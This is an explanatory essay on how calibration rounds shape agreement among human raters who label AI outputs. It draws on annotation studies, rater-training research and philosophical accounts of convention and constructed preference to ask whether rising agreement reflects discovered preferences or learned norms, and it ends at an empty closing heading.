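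Participants who agreed on the wording of a rule didn't always agree on its meaning. Everyone wanted the output to be free of hashtags, but if a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave out Nike altogether and another wanted it to include Nike without the symbol. One participant also said twice that they had marked an output as bad only to be consistent with their earlier marks. Such marks would raise measured intra-rater agreement even though they didn't reflect what the participant thought.

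Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't fully determine their criteria before they see a model's outputs. They also doubt that the criteria would become fixed with more time, since new outputs can always raise new questions. The evidence for this second claim is weaker, because the study was small and followed each participant for only one short session. Criteria might become much more stable after a few hundred outputs. The participants were also setting their own standards, so the study doesn't show how much raters drift when they apply a standard someone else has written.

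Anyone who changes a guideline partway through a campaign also has to decide what to do with the existing labels. To reduce the work, *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) proposes that a computer relabel every affected item whose label the new definition determines exactly, and that people review only a selection of the ambiguous ones. For example, if a new rule limited emails to a landlord to three sentences, a program could count the sentences and update the old labels, but if the rule required the emails to be "appropriately warm", someone would have to read them again.

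## How calibration rounds work and why agreement rises

Raters often find gaps in a guideline that its writers missed. Calibration rounds are meant to expose these gaps early, while raters are labeling a small shared batch, before they start on the thousands of items that the developer will use. Agreement usually rises between the first round and the last, but it can rise for reasons that don't make the labels any better.

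### The steps of a round

*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether AI tutors harm learning, for example by giving away an answer the student should have worked out. Six undergraduates checked that the sample student questions were realistic and scientifically sound. Three doctoral students with teaching experience then judged whether each question posed the risk assigned to it, and 24 workers from the crowdsourcing site Prolific made the same judgment using a simpler guideline.

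All of these raters began by reading definitions of 11 categories of risk and 48 narrower risks. For each category they studied three labeled examples (one clearly safe, one clearly unsafe and one borderline) with an explanation of the correct label. They then labeled a pilot batch on their own, with 30 items for the students and 15 for the Prolific workers. Afterward each group discussed its disagreements, and the Prolific workers did so in a shared document where a moderator answered them. To start the main task, raters had to match the accepted answers on at least 80 percent of the pilot items and get eight out of ten on a separate test, whose items came from outside the finished benchmark.

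Raters label the pilot items separately because a rater who has seen a colleague's label may copy it, hiding a disagreement that would have exposed a gap in the guideline.

But thirty items can't cover 48 narrower risks, and a pass mark on so few items lets some weak raters through. If the items are independent, a rater who matches the accepted answers 70 percent of the time in the long run would still pass the 30-item pilot on about 16 percent of attempts and the 15-item pilot on about 30 percent. The separate test also removed one of the seven undergraduates and nine of the 33 Prolific workers, so some of the agreement in the main task comes from screening, not training.

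In many campaigns, a calibration round changes the guideline as well as the raters. Suppose three raters compare the two landlord emails, and two pick the short one. When they discuss it, they find that nobody minds a friendly tone, and that the two rejected the longer email only because it offered to show the flat. The supervisor adds a rule against such offers, and the raters try it on a new batch of emails. If they still disagree too often, they hold another round.

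Someone then has to correct any earlier labels that break the new rule. In *The Causal News Corpus* (Tan, Hürriyetoğlu and colleagues, 2022), a curator looked for affected items after each major change and discussed them with all the raters. They changed 33 labels this way.

### Agreement from one round to the next

*You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement for every round of rater training. Two raters read conversations between a person in distress and a supporter. They labeled each of the distressed person's messages with one of seven levels of psychological defense, or with one of two other labels if the message showed no defense or was too vague to classify. For example, someone who blames a missed promotion entirely on a biased boss may be using a "disavowal" defense, while someone who plans to ask a colleague for help is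 using a mature one.

The raters labeled ten conversations in each round, then met to review their disagreements and update the guideline. Cohen's kappa was 0.496 in the first round and 0.426 in the second, then rose to 0.642 in the third and 0.667 in the fourth. The researchers also simplified the evaluation protocol after the first round.

Each round contained only about 115 messages, so these figures are imprecise. If the labels were distributed as they are in the finished dataset, each kappa has a standard error of about 0.06. The fall in the second round and the small rise in the fourth could easily be chance. The jump between the second and third rounds is harder to attribute to chance, but the real uncertainty is larger than the standard error suggests because messages from the same conversation tend to be alike.

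The raters probably weren't just remembering the answers they had discussed. They labeled 461 messages in total, which isn't divisible by four, so they can't have labeled the same ten conversations four times.

In the main task, kappa was 0.639 over 2,336 messages, so the improvement seems to have lasted. But the raters now saw labels suggested by an AI tool, which the researchers had refined during training using the raters' feedback. Two raters who see the same suggestion may agree because they both accept it.

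Agreement rose much less steadily in the project by Tan and colleagues, whose raters decided whether sentences from news reports about protests described a cause and its effect. The researchers discarded the first round's labels, and Krippendorff's alpha over the next five rounds was 0.30, 0.48, 0.26, 0.37 and 0.49. The guideline had stopped changing by the third round, so new wording can't explain the drop in the fourth. The researchers suggest that a much larger batch made raters less focused, and they traced most of the drop to one person. Without that rater's labels, alpha in the fourth round would have been 0.39.

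The earlier rise from 0.30 to 0.48 isn't clear evidence of learning either, because the researchers split the five raters into two groups between those rounds, which changed whose labels they were comparing. A project that had stopped measuring after the third round would have judged its raters much more favorably.

### Four causes of rising agreement

Agreement may rise because raters make fewer slips, have learned a criterion, or defer to someone, or because the task has become easier. These causes can operate together, but a developer can test for each.

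| Cause | Control | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer slips | Give each rater some of the same items early and late in training, without discussing them | Raters contradict themselves less often |
| A learned criterion | Use fresh items, only some of which fall under the new rule | Agreement rises mainly where the rule applies |
| Deference | Collect private labels on fresh items weeks later, or train separate groups under different leaders | Agreement falls back, or the groups settle on different answers |
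| An easier task or simpler guideline | Give the old and new versions to untrained raters, using the same items | Untrained raters also agree more under the new version |

Two raters with identical preferences will disagree if one of them misreads an email or clicks the wrong button. Suppose they both prefer the short email in every pair, but each slips on 15 percent of pairs. They will agree about 75 percent of the time. If practice cuts their slips to 5 percent, they will agree about 91 percent of the time, even though their preferences haven't changed. Giving each rater some items twice would reveal this improvement, but Abercrombie and colleagues found that researchers seldom report how consistent individual raters are.

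A learned criterion can differ considerably from the ordinary use of a word. Under Tan and colleagues' guideline, "The strike will continue till our demands are conceded" describes a cause and effect, because conceding the demands would end the strike. Many readers wouldn't call that sentence causal until they were taught the rule. Raters who have learned it can agree on sentences containing "till" or "unless" that they have never discussed, so fresh items are a better test of whether raters have learned the rule than items from the last meeting.

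A second pool of raters can show whether the written guideline states the criterion or only people who attended the meetings know it. When Tan and colleagues asked a crowd of laypeople to label their sentences, the crowd struggled to reproduce the trained raters' labels. This suggests that the trained raters had learned something the crowd hadn't, though the crowd may also have been less careful.

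Ariel and Laban (2026) got a more encouraging result from a second pool in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, a study of chatbots that comfort users instead of helping them. Raters imagined an answer without its purely supportive sentences, then judged whether the rest was still a useful reply. For example, if someone who had just lost their job asked what to do first, raters would mentally delete "You're not alone" but keep "file for unemployment today".

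Ariel and Laban did the main scoring themselves. They calibrated on ten shared answers, scored 4,134 answers separately, and discussed any scores that differed by at least two points on a four-point scale. Their weighted kappa for how badly comfort had displaced help was 0.76. They acknowledge that two people who wrote a rubric together will agree "almost by construction", so they recruited two outside raters through Prolific to score 191 of the answers. The outside raters' weighted kappa was 0.79 with each other and 0.82 with the researchers. Evidently they could apply the rubric without having helped to write it, but the rubric told them what to look for, so their agreement doesn't show that they would have chosen the same standard.

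Deference is harder to detect. A rater may change her label in a meeting because a colleague has persuaded her, because the colleague is senior, or because she wants the meeting to end, and the recorded label is the same in each case. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by a union and an advocacy group, lists unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training among the workers' conditions. A rater who isn't sure how the company will evaluate her has a good reason to copy whoever seems to know the accepted answer.

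Separate groups would help expose this. If raters agree closely within each group, but one group prefers short emails and another prefers friendly ones, the leaders have probably supplied the preference. A delayed private retest would catch raters who only went along with the leader in the meeting, but not those who adopted the leader's opinion and kept it. The training procedures that Na, Hazra, Tan, and Ariel and Laban describe include neither control.

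Finally, developers can raise agreement by making the task easier. On a scale from "slightly better" to "much better", two raters who both prefer the friendly email may still give different labels. If the developer asks only which email is better, they will agree without having learned anything. Na and colleagues similarly asked raters for seven levels of defense rather than the roughly 30 specific mechanisms in the clinical scale, partly because raters can identify the levels more reliably. This was sensible because short written conversations don't contain enough evidence to identify a mechanism. But agreement on broad categories shouldn't count as evidence that raters have become more skilled.

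Agreement also depends on how difficult the items are. Hazra and colleagues found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82 when undergraduates checked the science, 0.74 when doctoral students judged the risk, and 0.69 when Prolific workers judged the risk. They attribute the decline to increasingly difficult judgments and the use of non-experts. Within a single campaign, a developer can assign items to rounds at random to avoid mistaking easier items for better raters.

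### Weekly feedback from an expert

All four controls concern why raters agree, not whether they are right. To address whether they are right, Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating the Annotators*, added an expert in argumentation and persuasion to a campaign on internet memes. Professional raters at two companies looked for 22 persuasion techniques, including smears, slogans and appeals to fear. Some techniques appear in the words alone, while others depend on the picture. In one anti-vaccine meme, the caption contains a thought-terminating cliché, a stock phrase that discourages further argument, and the caption and picture together suggest an oversimplified cause.

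Raters prepared with a guideline, a video tutorial and a practice sample that included several uses of every technique. Two raters then labeled each meme separately, first from its text and then from the whole image. Afterward, they met with a consolidator, a colleague who helped them agree on a final set of labels. Every week, an expert relabeled about 100 of the memes, reported the errors and met with the team to discuss them. The expert checked 1,360 of the 9,000 memes labeled by one company and 301 of the 1,000 labeled by the other.

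At the larger company, individual raters' average kappa with the expert ranged from 0.13 to 0.38 over the campaign. The consolidated labels had a much higher kappa with the expert, from 0.46 to 0.61. Discussion therefore brought the labels closer to the expert's as well as to each other. Some of this may have come from earlier weekly meetings, in which the expert had told the team what to look for. Agreement would also have been higher if the expert could see the consolidated labels while relabeling.

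Over the weekly sessions, agreement between raters correlated only weakly with agreement with the expert, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Bassi and colleagues conclude that inter-rater agreement can't be the only check on quality. But the campaign at the larger company lasted only about 13 weeks, and with 13 data points a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.55 to be significant at the 5 percent level. The study could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

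The researchers also sorted the errors in the consolidated labels by type:

| Type of error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missed: the expert found a technique that the team hadn't labeled | 1,102 | 55 percent |
| Incorrect: the team labeled a technique that the expert considered absent | 706 | 35 percent |
| Substituted: both marked the same passage but named different techniques | 193 | 10 percent |

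At the larger company, errors were significantly less common in the third and fourth weeks, and in all the later weeks combined, than in the first week, before the team had received any feedback. Incorrect labels tended to come in bursts. In the third and seventh weeks, for instance, the team wrongly applied a few labels such as "repetition" and "loaded language" many times, but these errors soon fell after feedback. Missed techniques remained common for much of the campaign, and the smaller company's results showed a similar pattern.

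Bassi and colleagues think wrong labels and missed techniques have different causes. A rater who applies the wrong label has noticed something manipulative but misunderstood a definition, which an expert can explain. A rater who misses a technique may be overloaded or distracted, or may read the meme differently, so a better definition won't necessarily help.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that the study had no control group. An unusually bad week is likely to be followed by a better one even without feedback, because bad weeks are partly bad luck. The team might also have improved through practice alone. To test whether the feedback helped, the researchers would have needed a similar team that labeled the same memes without meeting the expert.

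Because experts are expensive, Bassi and colleagues also built a model of how often one should step in. If the team's probability of error is $p$, and the expert finds and discusses $Z$ errors, the new probability is

$$p' = \frac{p}{1 + bZ}$$

where $b$ measures how much the team learns from each error. In their example, $b$ is 0.00046 and the expert checks 362 labeling decisions. A team that is wrong 80 percent of the time would make about 290 errors in those decisions, and discussing them would reduce its error rate to about 71 percent. The model weighs the cost of undetected errors against the expert's fee to decide how long to wait before the next session. It gave an estimated total cost of 4,716 units, compared with 5,469 for the regular schedule that the campaign actually used.

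The researchers warn against taking this saving literally. In the model, feedback can only lower the error rate, but the real rate jumped around the seventh and eleventh sessions. The model also treats all errors alike, even though feedback reduced missed techniques less than other errors. A campaign in which most errors are missed techniques may need shorter shifts or fewer techniques to look for at once more than another meeting with the expert.

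### Evidence from older research on training

Psychologists had studied similar training for decades, mostly to improve how managers rate employees. They came to favor frame-of-reference training, which closely resembles a calibration round. A trainer defines each quality to be rated and describes good and poor examples. Trainees rate a practice performance and discuss their scores, and the trainer explains the target score.

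Woehr and Huffcutt (1994) reviewed the early research on frame-of-reference training and three alternatives, such as warning raters about common errors, in a meta-analysis titled *Rater training for performance appraisal*. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) updated it in *Rater training revisited*, with more than four times as many studies. They conclude that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate, but how much depends on how researchers measure accuracy. Borman's differential accuracy, one of the measures that improved most, measures how well a rater's scores follow the differences between the people being rated.

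These studies are much better evidence than a rising kappa in a single project, because they compare ratings with target scores. But the target scores usually come from experts who discussed the performances until they agreed, so a trainee can become more "accurate" by learning a criterion that the experts settled on in their own calibration round.

*Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy* says the training's ultimate goal is to teach raters a shared conception of performance. In its experiment, trained raters' ideas of what made a performance good were closer to a reference standard than those of a control group. Raters whose ideas were closer to the standard also gave more accurate scores. Frame-of-reference training, at least, seems to work partly by teaching raters a criterion, not just by making them more careful.

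McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, tested which parts of the training matter, using a more demanding control group than earlier studies had. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. Instruction about how to rate raised agreement between raters but didn't make them more accurate than the control group. A vendor that measures only inter-rater agreement would therefore count training as a success even if it didn't improve accuracy.

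Training doesn't always have a detectable effect. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training, then had them assess trainees stitching and tying knots. The training had no significant effect on the assessment tools. With so few surgeons, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and experienced surgeons may already have shared a standard. Its design is still a useful example for AI developers because it included an untrained group and measured agreement again after a delay.

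Research on essay marking can distinguish between raters becoming more consistent and raters coming to share a standard. Cushing Weigle (1998), in *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, studied 16 raters, half of them inexperienced, who scored overlapping sets of essays before and after training. The sets were drawn from 60 essays written for an English placement exam at the University of California, Los Angeles. The study used a statistical model to separate each rater's severity, meaning a general tendency to give low scores, from how consistently they scored.

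Before training, the inexperienced raters tended to be more severe and less consistent than the experienced ones. Training narrowed the gap between the two groups and made most raters more consistent, but significant differences in severity remained. Cushing Weigle concludes that training is better at making each rater's scores predictable than at making different raters give the same scores.

This result may not apply equally to every kind of AI feedback. A rater's severity doesn't affect her choice when she must pick one of two emails, but it does matter when she scores each email separately or can reject both. A vendor that uses such scores should measure each rater's severity even if everyone has passed the calibration round.

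### What makes the expert's label correct

Gold items and expert reviews solve the problem of raters agreeing on the wrong answer only if the accepted answer has some support beyond the expert's own opinion.

In the meme campaign, part of that support comes from the definitions. An expert can point out that a meme blames a complicated problem on a single cause, and a rater who had overlooked this can check it for herself. "Loaded language" is defined much less precisely, as words with strong emotional implications. If the expert counts "disgraceful" as loaded and the raters consider it ordinary political talk, every use of the word adds to the 1,102 missed techniques. Some of the errors that persisted after feedback may therefore have been consistent disagreements about how broadly to apply a definition.

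Bassi and colleagues had members of the research team informally review a sample of the expert's labels, and they acknowledge that experts can disagree and make mistakes. A stronger check would have two experts who have never met the raters label the same memes separately. If the two experts' kappa were 0.9, the team's kappa of 0.46 to 0.61 would leave much room to improve. If the experts' kappa were only 0.55, the team would already agree with an expert about as well as another expert does, and further training would mostly teach raters one expert's habits. This check would also help separate better judgment from deference, because the raters couldn't have learned what these experts wanted.

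A second expert helps less with a question of taste. Someone experienced in renting out flats might correctly say which email is more likely to get the tenant her deposit back, but that doesn't determine which email a rater prefers. If two such experts agreed, that would show only that they share a view.

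## Preferences, policies and conventions as things a label can record

When a rater marks answer A as better, the label may record a preference she already had, a preference she formed while rating, someone else's policy, or a convention among the raters. High agreement means something different in each case, even though the label looks the same.

Suppose a user asks how to remove limescale from a kettle. Answer A says to boil equal parts of water and white vinegar, leave the mixture for an hour and rinse. Answer B gives the same method, plus a citric acid alternative, advice on how often to descale, and a warning to check the manufacturer's instructions. Both answers are correct, and the rater picks A.

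### Four meanings of "A is better"

She may be reporting a preference she already had. In that case she liked short answers to household questions before she joined the campaign, and she would favor A whether the developer asked her to choose between the answers or to score each one. Because this preference exists independently of the developer's question, she can report it wrongly, for instance by clicking the wrong button.

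She may instead have a constructed preference. She has never thought about kettle advice, but she sees that both answers contain the same method, decides that the rest of B is padding, and picks A. If the previous pair had included an answer that would ruin someone's coffee machine, she might have noticed B's warning first and picked B, and that label would be just as honest.

A label records a policy if the rater picks answer A because the guideline tells raters to prefer the shorter of two correct answers. She would switch to answer B if the developer reversed the rule, regardless of her own preference or what her colleagues did.

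Finally, she may pick A because the other raters pick short answers. The philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) analyzes such behavior as the solution to a coordination problem, in which people want to act in step and have more than one way to do it. In Lewis's hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Residents came to expect the original caller to ring back while the other person waited. The reverse would have worked too, but if both had called or both had waited, they wouldn't have got through.

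In Lewis's first, rough definition, a regularity in people's behavior is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives a stricter version, which also requires an alternative that everyone would prefer to follow if nearly everyone else did, and requires these facts to be common knowledge. The alternative need not be equally good. Lewis thinks it would have been slightly less convenient in Oberlin for the person called to ring back after a call was cut off, since that person might not know the caller's number.

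Policies and conventions are easy to confuse when a vendor punishes raters who depart from the usual answer. Lewis argues that driving on the right is a convention in America even though drivers risk a fine for driving on the left, because they would switch sides if everyone else did, whether or not the police enforced the law. Suppose a vendor fires raters who fail gold items, and the gold items favor short answers. If a rater would keep choosing short answers even after all her colleagues had switched to long ones, she is following the vendor's policy. If the vendor checks only whether she matches the majority, she has a reason to switch with them, and her label records a convention.

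A policy can also turn into a convention. Lewis describes four campers who agree to search for firewood in different directions. Years later they have forgotten the agreement, and one of them has left. His replacement never promised anything, but he goes in the remaining direction because he knows the others won't be there. In a long campaign, a supervisor's ruling from the first week could survive the same way. Most of the raters who heard it leave, nobody adds it to the guideline, and new raters follow it because everyone else does.

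*Convention for One Thought* (2026) extends the idea to a single person who coordinates with her own past and future selves. This fits the participant in Shankar and colleagues' study who marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks. A rater's steady labels over several months may therefore reflect a rule she once adopted for convenience rather than a stable preference.

### A factual error, a question of length and a refusal

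The four meanings matter least when one answer contains a factual error. A rater who accepts "28" as the number of days from 3 March to 1 April is wrong, whatever she prefers and whatever her colleagues chose. Lewis's definition of a convention depends on what people want from one another, not on whether the answer is correct, so raters who care only about matching could still settle on "28", though that convention would serve the developer badly.

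For the two kettle answers, all four meanings are plausible, and you can't tell from the label which is right. A rater's written reason may not help much either, because "A is more concise" could come from a lifelong taste, something she has just noticed, a rule, or what the team usually says.

A borderline refusal is harder to classify. Suppose a user says she is locked out of her flat and asks how to open the door without a key. One answer explains how to slide a plastic card past the latch, and the other declines and suggests calling the landlord or a locksmith. Some raters will already have firm views about such requests, while others may decide according to whether they first picture a stranded tenant or a burglar. But the developer is responsible for what its chatbot tells people, so it may want raters to set these reactions aside and apply its policy. The question is also partly factual,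 since the case for refusing is weaker if burglars already know the trick.

### The argument from discovery

The most optimistic reading of rising agreement comes from economics. Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). People have coherent preferences, on this hypothesis, but act on them badly when a task is unfamiliar. With incentives and experience, they "acquire an understanding of what they want through a process of reflection and practice", in a passage quoted by Tufano (2008), in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*

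Applied to raters, the argument assumes that each rater has a stable ordering of possible answers. On this account, raters at first misread answers, overlook important details or give too much weight to a striking phrase, and practice and feedback remove these errors without changing the ordering. If the raters then agree, they must have shared an ordering all along, and calibration only revealed it.

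The hypothesis does not fully support that last step. As people come to understand their own tastes, they may find that they disagree more than they thought. Tufano points out that, if Plott is right, the spread of valuations within a group can go up or down with experience. We should expect agreement to rise only if the raters had similar preferences to begin with, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

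The argument can also require a great deal of early error. Suppose 60 percent of a pool pick the short kettle answer in the first week and 95 percent pick it in the last. If the final labels contain no errors, 95 percent preferred the short answer from the start. Assuming that every rater was equally likely to make an error in the first week, the error rate $e$ satisfies

$$0.95(1-e) + 0.05e = 0.60$$

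so $e$ is about 0.39. Nearly four in ten of the first labels would have been errors, which is a lot for people comparing two short pieces of advice. If raters slipped independently at that rate, they would repeat their own label on a retest only about 52 percent of the time, though a retest would miss a consistent error, such as always being impressed by length.

A more basic objection is that Plott's choosers and raters learn from different things. Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, explain how a market can correct a mistake. Suppose a lottery ticket is worth £4 to its owner, but she asks for £6. If the market price is £5, she misses a sale that would have left her £1 better off, so she has a reason to ask for less next time. The researchers call this market discipline. If the price had been £7, she would have sold the ticket anyway and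 learned nothing from her mistake.

Even in a market, it can be hard to tell whether someone is learning what she wants. When the owner lowers her price from £6, she moves toward both her own valuation of £4 and the market price of £5. Someone with no clear valuation might make the same change by copying the market. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, call this second explanation the shaping hypothesis, which holds that people's preferences adjust to the prices they see.

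Calibration is much closer to shaping than to market discipline, because a rater usually bears none of the consequences that matter to the user. She doesn't descale the kettle, so she never finds out whether she would have missed the extra advice. If she picks B and the leader of the calibration round says A, she learns what the leader wants. Ignoring this lowers her quality score, which gives her a reason to pick A next time even if she would rather have received B.

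A developer could bring raters closer to Plott's conditions by letting them use the answers. A programmer who maintains two pieces of code for a week may discover on her own that she prefers the longer, better documented one. If several programmers separately reached that conclusion, their agreement would be much better evidence of a shared preference than agreement after a meeting.

The hypothesis has a mixed record even when choices have real consequences. *Revealing preference discovery* (Ferreira and Gravel) notes that choices became more consistent with experience in several experiments, but *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) describes tests in which violations of standard theory often persisted.

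Sugden also describes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's objection that Plott was wrong to use psychology only to explain mistakes. People overestimate distances in fog because they treat blur as a sign of distance. The same habit helps them judge distances accurately in clear weather, so a good theory has to explain the accurate judgments too. Likewise, a developer who investigates early disagreements but not the final labels may miss a habit behind both. For example, raters who treat length as a sign of effort will choose well when the longer answer is more careful, but badly when it is padded.

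### The argument from convention

The opposing argument is that a pool of raters could settle on any of several stable ways of judging. Raters can agree closely by always choosing the shorter correct answer or by always choosing the more complete one. If a vendor rewards raters for matching each other, they have a reason to judge the way they expect their colleagues to, so high agreement shows that they matched each other but not that they like the answers they chose.

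A simple model shows how far this could go. Suppose a rater gets one point if her label matches that of a randomly chosen colleague, and choosing the answer she really prefers is worth another $b$ points to her. She prefers long answers, but expects a share $q$ of her colleagues to choose the short one. Choosing the short answer is worth $q$ points on average, and choosing the long one is worth $(1-q)+b$. She will therefore choose the short answer if

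$$q > \frac{1+b}{2}$$

If $b$ is 0.2, she joins the majority once she expects more than 60 percent of the pool to choose the short answer. A few examples from a supervisor might create that expectation, and every rater who acts on it makes it more accurate. The whole pool could end up choosing short answers even if every rater preferred long ones.

Lewis allows for conventions that leave everyone worse off than they could be. If hunters could catch a stag together but each goes after rabbits because the others do, hunting rabbits is a convention too. It persists because nobody can catch a stag alone.

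Asking raters whether they are following a convention may not settle the matter, because they may not know. Tyler Burge, in a criticism of Lewis summarized by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagines an isolated society whose members believe their language is the only possible one. Burge argues that they still speak it by convention. Similarly, a rater who has worked in only one pool may prefer shorter answers by convention but think they are simply better.

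Raters can also agree without following a convention. Those who separately count the days from 3 March to 1 April will agree on 29 without trying to match anyone. Where careful people can defend only one answer, agreement between independent labels is good evidence that the raters found it. The case for a convention is also weaker in a campaign that doesn't check raters against one another, because they gain nothing by matching.

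Calling something a convention also doesn't show that it is arbitrary in every respect. Some philosophers, including Cailin O'Connor, think that conventionality comes in degrees, depending partly on how likely a different solution was to emerge. The count of days would be near one end of the scale and the length of kettle advice much nearer the other, with many refusals somewhere in between.

A convention can also serve its purpose well. If most users read the chatbot's answers on a phone in the kitchen, a shared habit of choosing short answers could produce a better chatbot than careful reports of each rater's taste. The developer can check this by asking users, since agreement between raters doesn't measure how well the answers suit the people who read them.

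### Preferences that people build

The psychologist Paul Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review, that people often have no preference until someone asks for one. The two previous arguments can make it sound as if raters always have one, even if they hide it to fit in. Slovic quotes a story about three baseball umpires explaining how they judge pitches. One calls them as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the evidence on preferences best supports the third umpire.

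Much of that evidence concerns people who reverse their preferences when a researcher asks in a different way. In a Las Vegas casino, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers pairs of bets. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and otherwise lost 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and otherwise lost 5. Both were worth nine chips on average. Participants chose the two bets about equally often, but when asked to name a selling price for each, about 88 percent put a higher price on the bet with the bigger prize. So did 87 percent of those who had just chosen the safer bet.

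Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the risk, while people choosing pay more attention to the chance of winning. Neither method obviously reveals the true preference. Similarly, a developer who asks raters to choose an answer might get a different ordering from one who asks them to score each answer, even if no rater is careless.

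Slovic limits this account to important, complex or perhaps unfamiliar options, and takes the idea that people build preferences on the spot from Payne, Bettman and Johnson's *Behavioral Decision Research* (1992). People may ignore what the options have in common, rely on the most prominent difference, or look for extra considerations supporting one side. The rater who discounted the method that both kettle answers shared was using the first of these strategies. If the guideline had just reminded her that incomplete advice can damage appliances, the same strategy could have led her to B.

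On this view, untrained raters also build their preferences from whatever they notice, so calibration doesn't contaminate a pure preference. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare measuring such preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, and propose a "building code" to avoid common faults. A developer who accepts this should worry less about whether training influenced the raters and more about how. Raters who have time to read both answers and hear arguments for each side have a better basis for a preference than raters who see only the leader's choice.

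Isoni and colleagues found that irrelevant prices influenced what people would accept for a lottery ticket, but they consider it too extreme to call preferences completely malleable. People may have rough preferences that can still be influenced.

In emails that Sugden published, Kahneman suggested that people can sometimes say which of their inconsistent answers better expresses their "true self". He and Amos Tversky had informally asked people whether they would replace a lost theater ticket, and whether they would still buy a ticket after losing the price of one in cash. People who answered the lost-ticket question first often changed their answer after hearing the lost-cash question, but those who heard the questions in the opposite order kept theirs. With other problems, people could not say which of their answers was right. A developer could show raters their labels from the first and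 last weeks and ask which they stand by. Sugden doubts that such judgments are stable, and a rater who has just finished months of training may endorse only what she learned there.

### Policies and perspectives

On the policy view, a rater's job is to apply a standard, and high agreement shows that the instruction worked. This view fits what Röttger and colleagues call prescriptive annotation, and it suits developers who don't need to know what raters prefer.

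This is a reasonable defense of calibration, but the same question then applies to the guideline's author. The author may have preferred short answers for years, formed the preference while writing the rule, or copied the rule from another company because users had come to expect short answers. The reason may also have had nothing to do with preference, such as the cost of generating longer answers. Thousands of labels that follow the rule are evidence of how well raters understood it, but not of which explanation is true or whether users would agree with the rule.

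Perspectivists, by contrast, think that developers should preserve disagreement by keeping the individual labels in a dataset, and preferably some information about who gave them, instead of reducing them to a single correct answer. If 60 percent of people prefer the short kettle answer and 40 percent the long one, the split itself is the result to report. A calibration round that turns it into 95 percent for the short answer loses information, even if it greatly improves kappa.

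Perspectivists can still correct someone who miscounts the days in March, because that is a mistake rather than a difference in perspective. Refusals are harder for them, because the chatbot has to either explain how to open the door or decline, and an accurate record of the disagreement doesn't determine which it should do. Their best reply is that someone has to make that decision anyway, and that it is better to make it openly, knowing how opinion divides, than to hide it in the training of raters.

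### Two pools trained under opposite rules

In a hypothetical campaign, a vendor recruits 400 raters from one population and assigns them at random to two equal pools. Before any training, 60 percent of the raters in each pool choose the shorter answer in pairs like the one about the kettle. The vendor then teaches one pool to prefer the shorter of two correct answers and the other to prefer the more complete one. After several calibration rounds, 95 percent of the raters in each pool choose the answer their rule favors.

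Any two raters from the same pool now agree on about 90 percent of answer pairs, so both campaigns look equally successful. The developer then runs two tests. While the raters are still working, both pools label the same new pairs under their usual guidelines. Six months after the raters leave, a researcher with no connection to the vendor shows them more pairs and asks which answer they would rather receive. They answer privately, and their fee is the same whatever they choose.

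| View | Same pairs during the campaign | Personal choices after leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Both pools choose alike, because they came from the same population | Both pools choose alike, perhaps more consistently than before training |
| Convention | The pools choose opposite answers | The difference fades, because raters no longer need to match anyone |
| Construction | The pools choose opposite answers, because each rule makes a different quality salient | The result depends on how the researcher asks, and a difference may remain if the old rule still comes to mind |
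| Policy | The pools choose opposite answers, as instructed | Both pools return to their own preferences, unless applying the rule changed them |
| Perspectivism | The pools choose opposite answers, and each hides a minority view | The original split reappears if raters had only set their views aside |

If the two pools settle on opposite answers during the campaign, agreement within each pool can't have revealed an existing shared preference in both. Two random samples from one population can't differ so much that nearly everyone in one prefers short answers and nearly everyone in the other prefers long ones. Tufano applies the same reasoning to markets. If people are discovering their preferences, randomly assigned groups should keep the same average valuation, but if prices are shaping preferences, the groups can move apart while the members of each become more alike. The results of Tufano's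 experiment fit the shaping explanation better.

A defender of the discovery view could reply that the raters knew what they preferred and were only obeying the rule. Testing the raters after they leave the campaign helps check this. If both pools then make the same choices, the rule probably didn't change their preferences, but by the defender's own account, the campaign's labels didn't record those preferences. If the pools still differ after six months, and the result holds across several differently worded questions, training probably changed what the raters like. The construction view is compatible with either result, which makes it harder to refute than the others.

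Neither test separates a policy from a convention, because raters who obey a rule and raters who match their colleagues could give the same labels in both tests. To tell them apart, the developer could privately tell a few raters in the first pool that the rule about short answers no longer applies, while letting them see that their colleagues still follow it. Raters who were applying the policy would go back to choosing for themselves, while those who were following a convention would keep choosing short answers as long as they expected their colleagues to do so and the vendor still rewarded them for matching.

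The developer would also have to decide how to use the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first pool's labels give the short kettle answer a lead of about 2.9 points, and the second pool's labels give the long answer the same lead. If the developer combined equal numbers of labels from the two trained pools, the lead would be zero and the reward model would score the two answers equally, although hardly any rater in either pool had labeled them equally good.

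## Evidence on whether calibrated agreement is discovered or made

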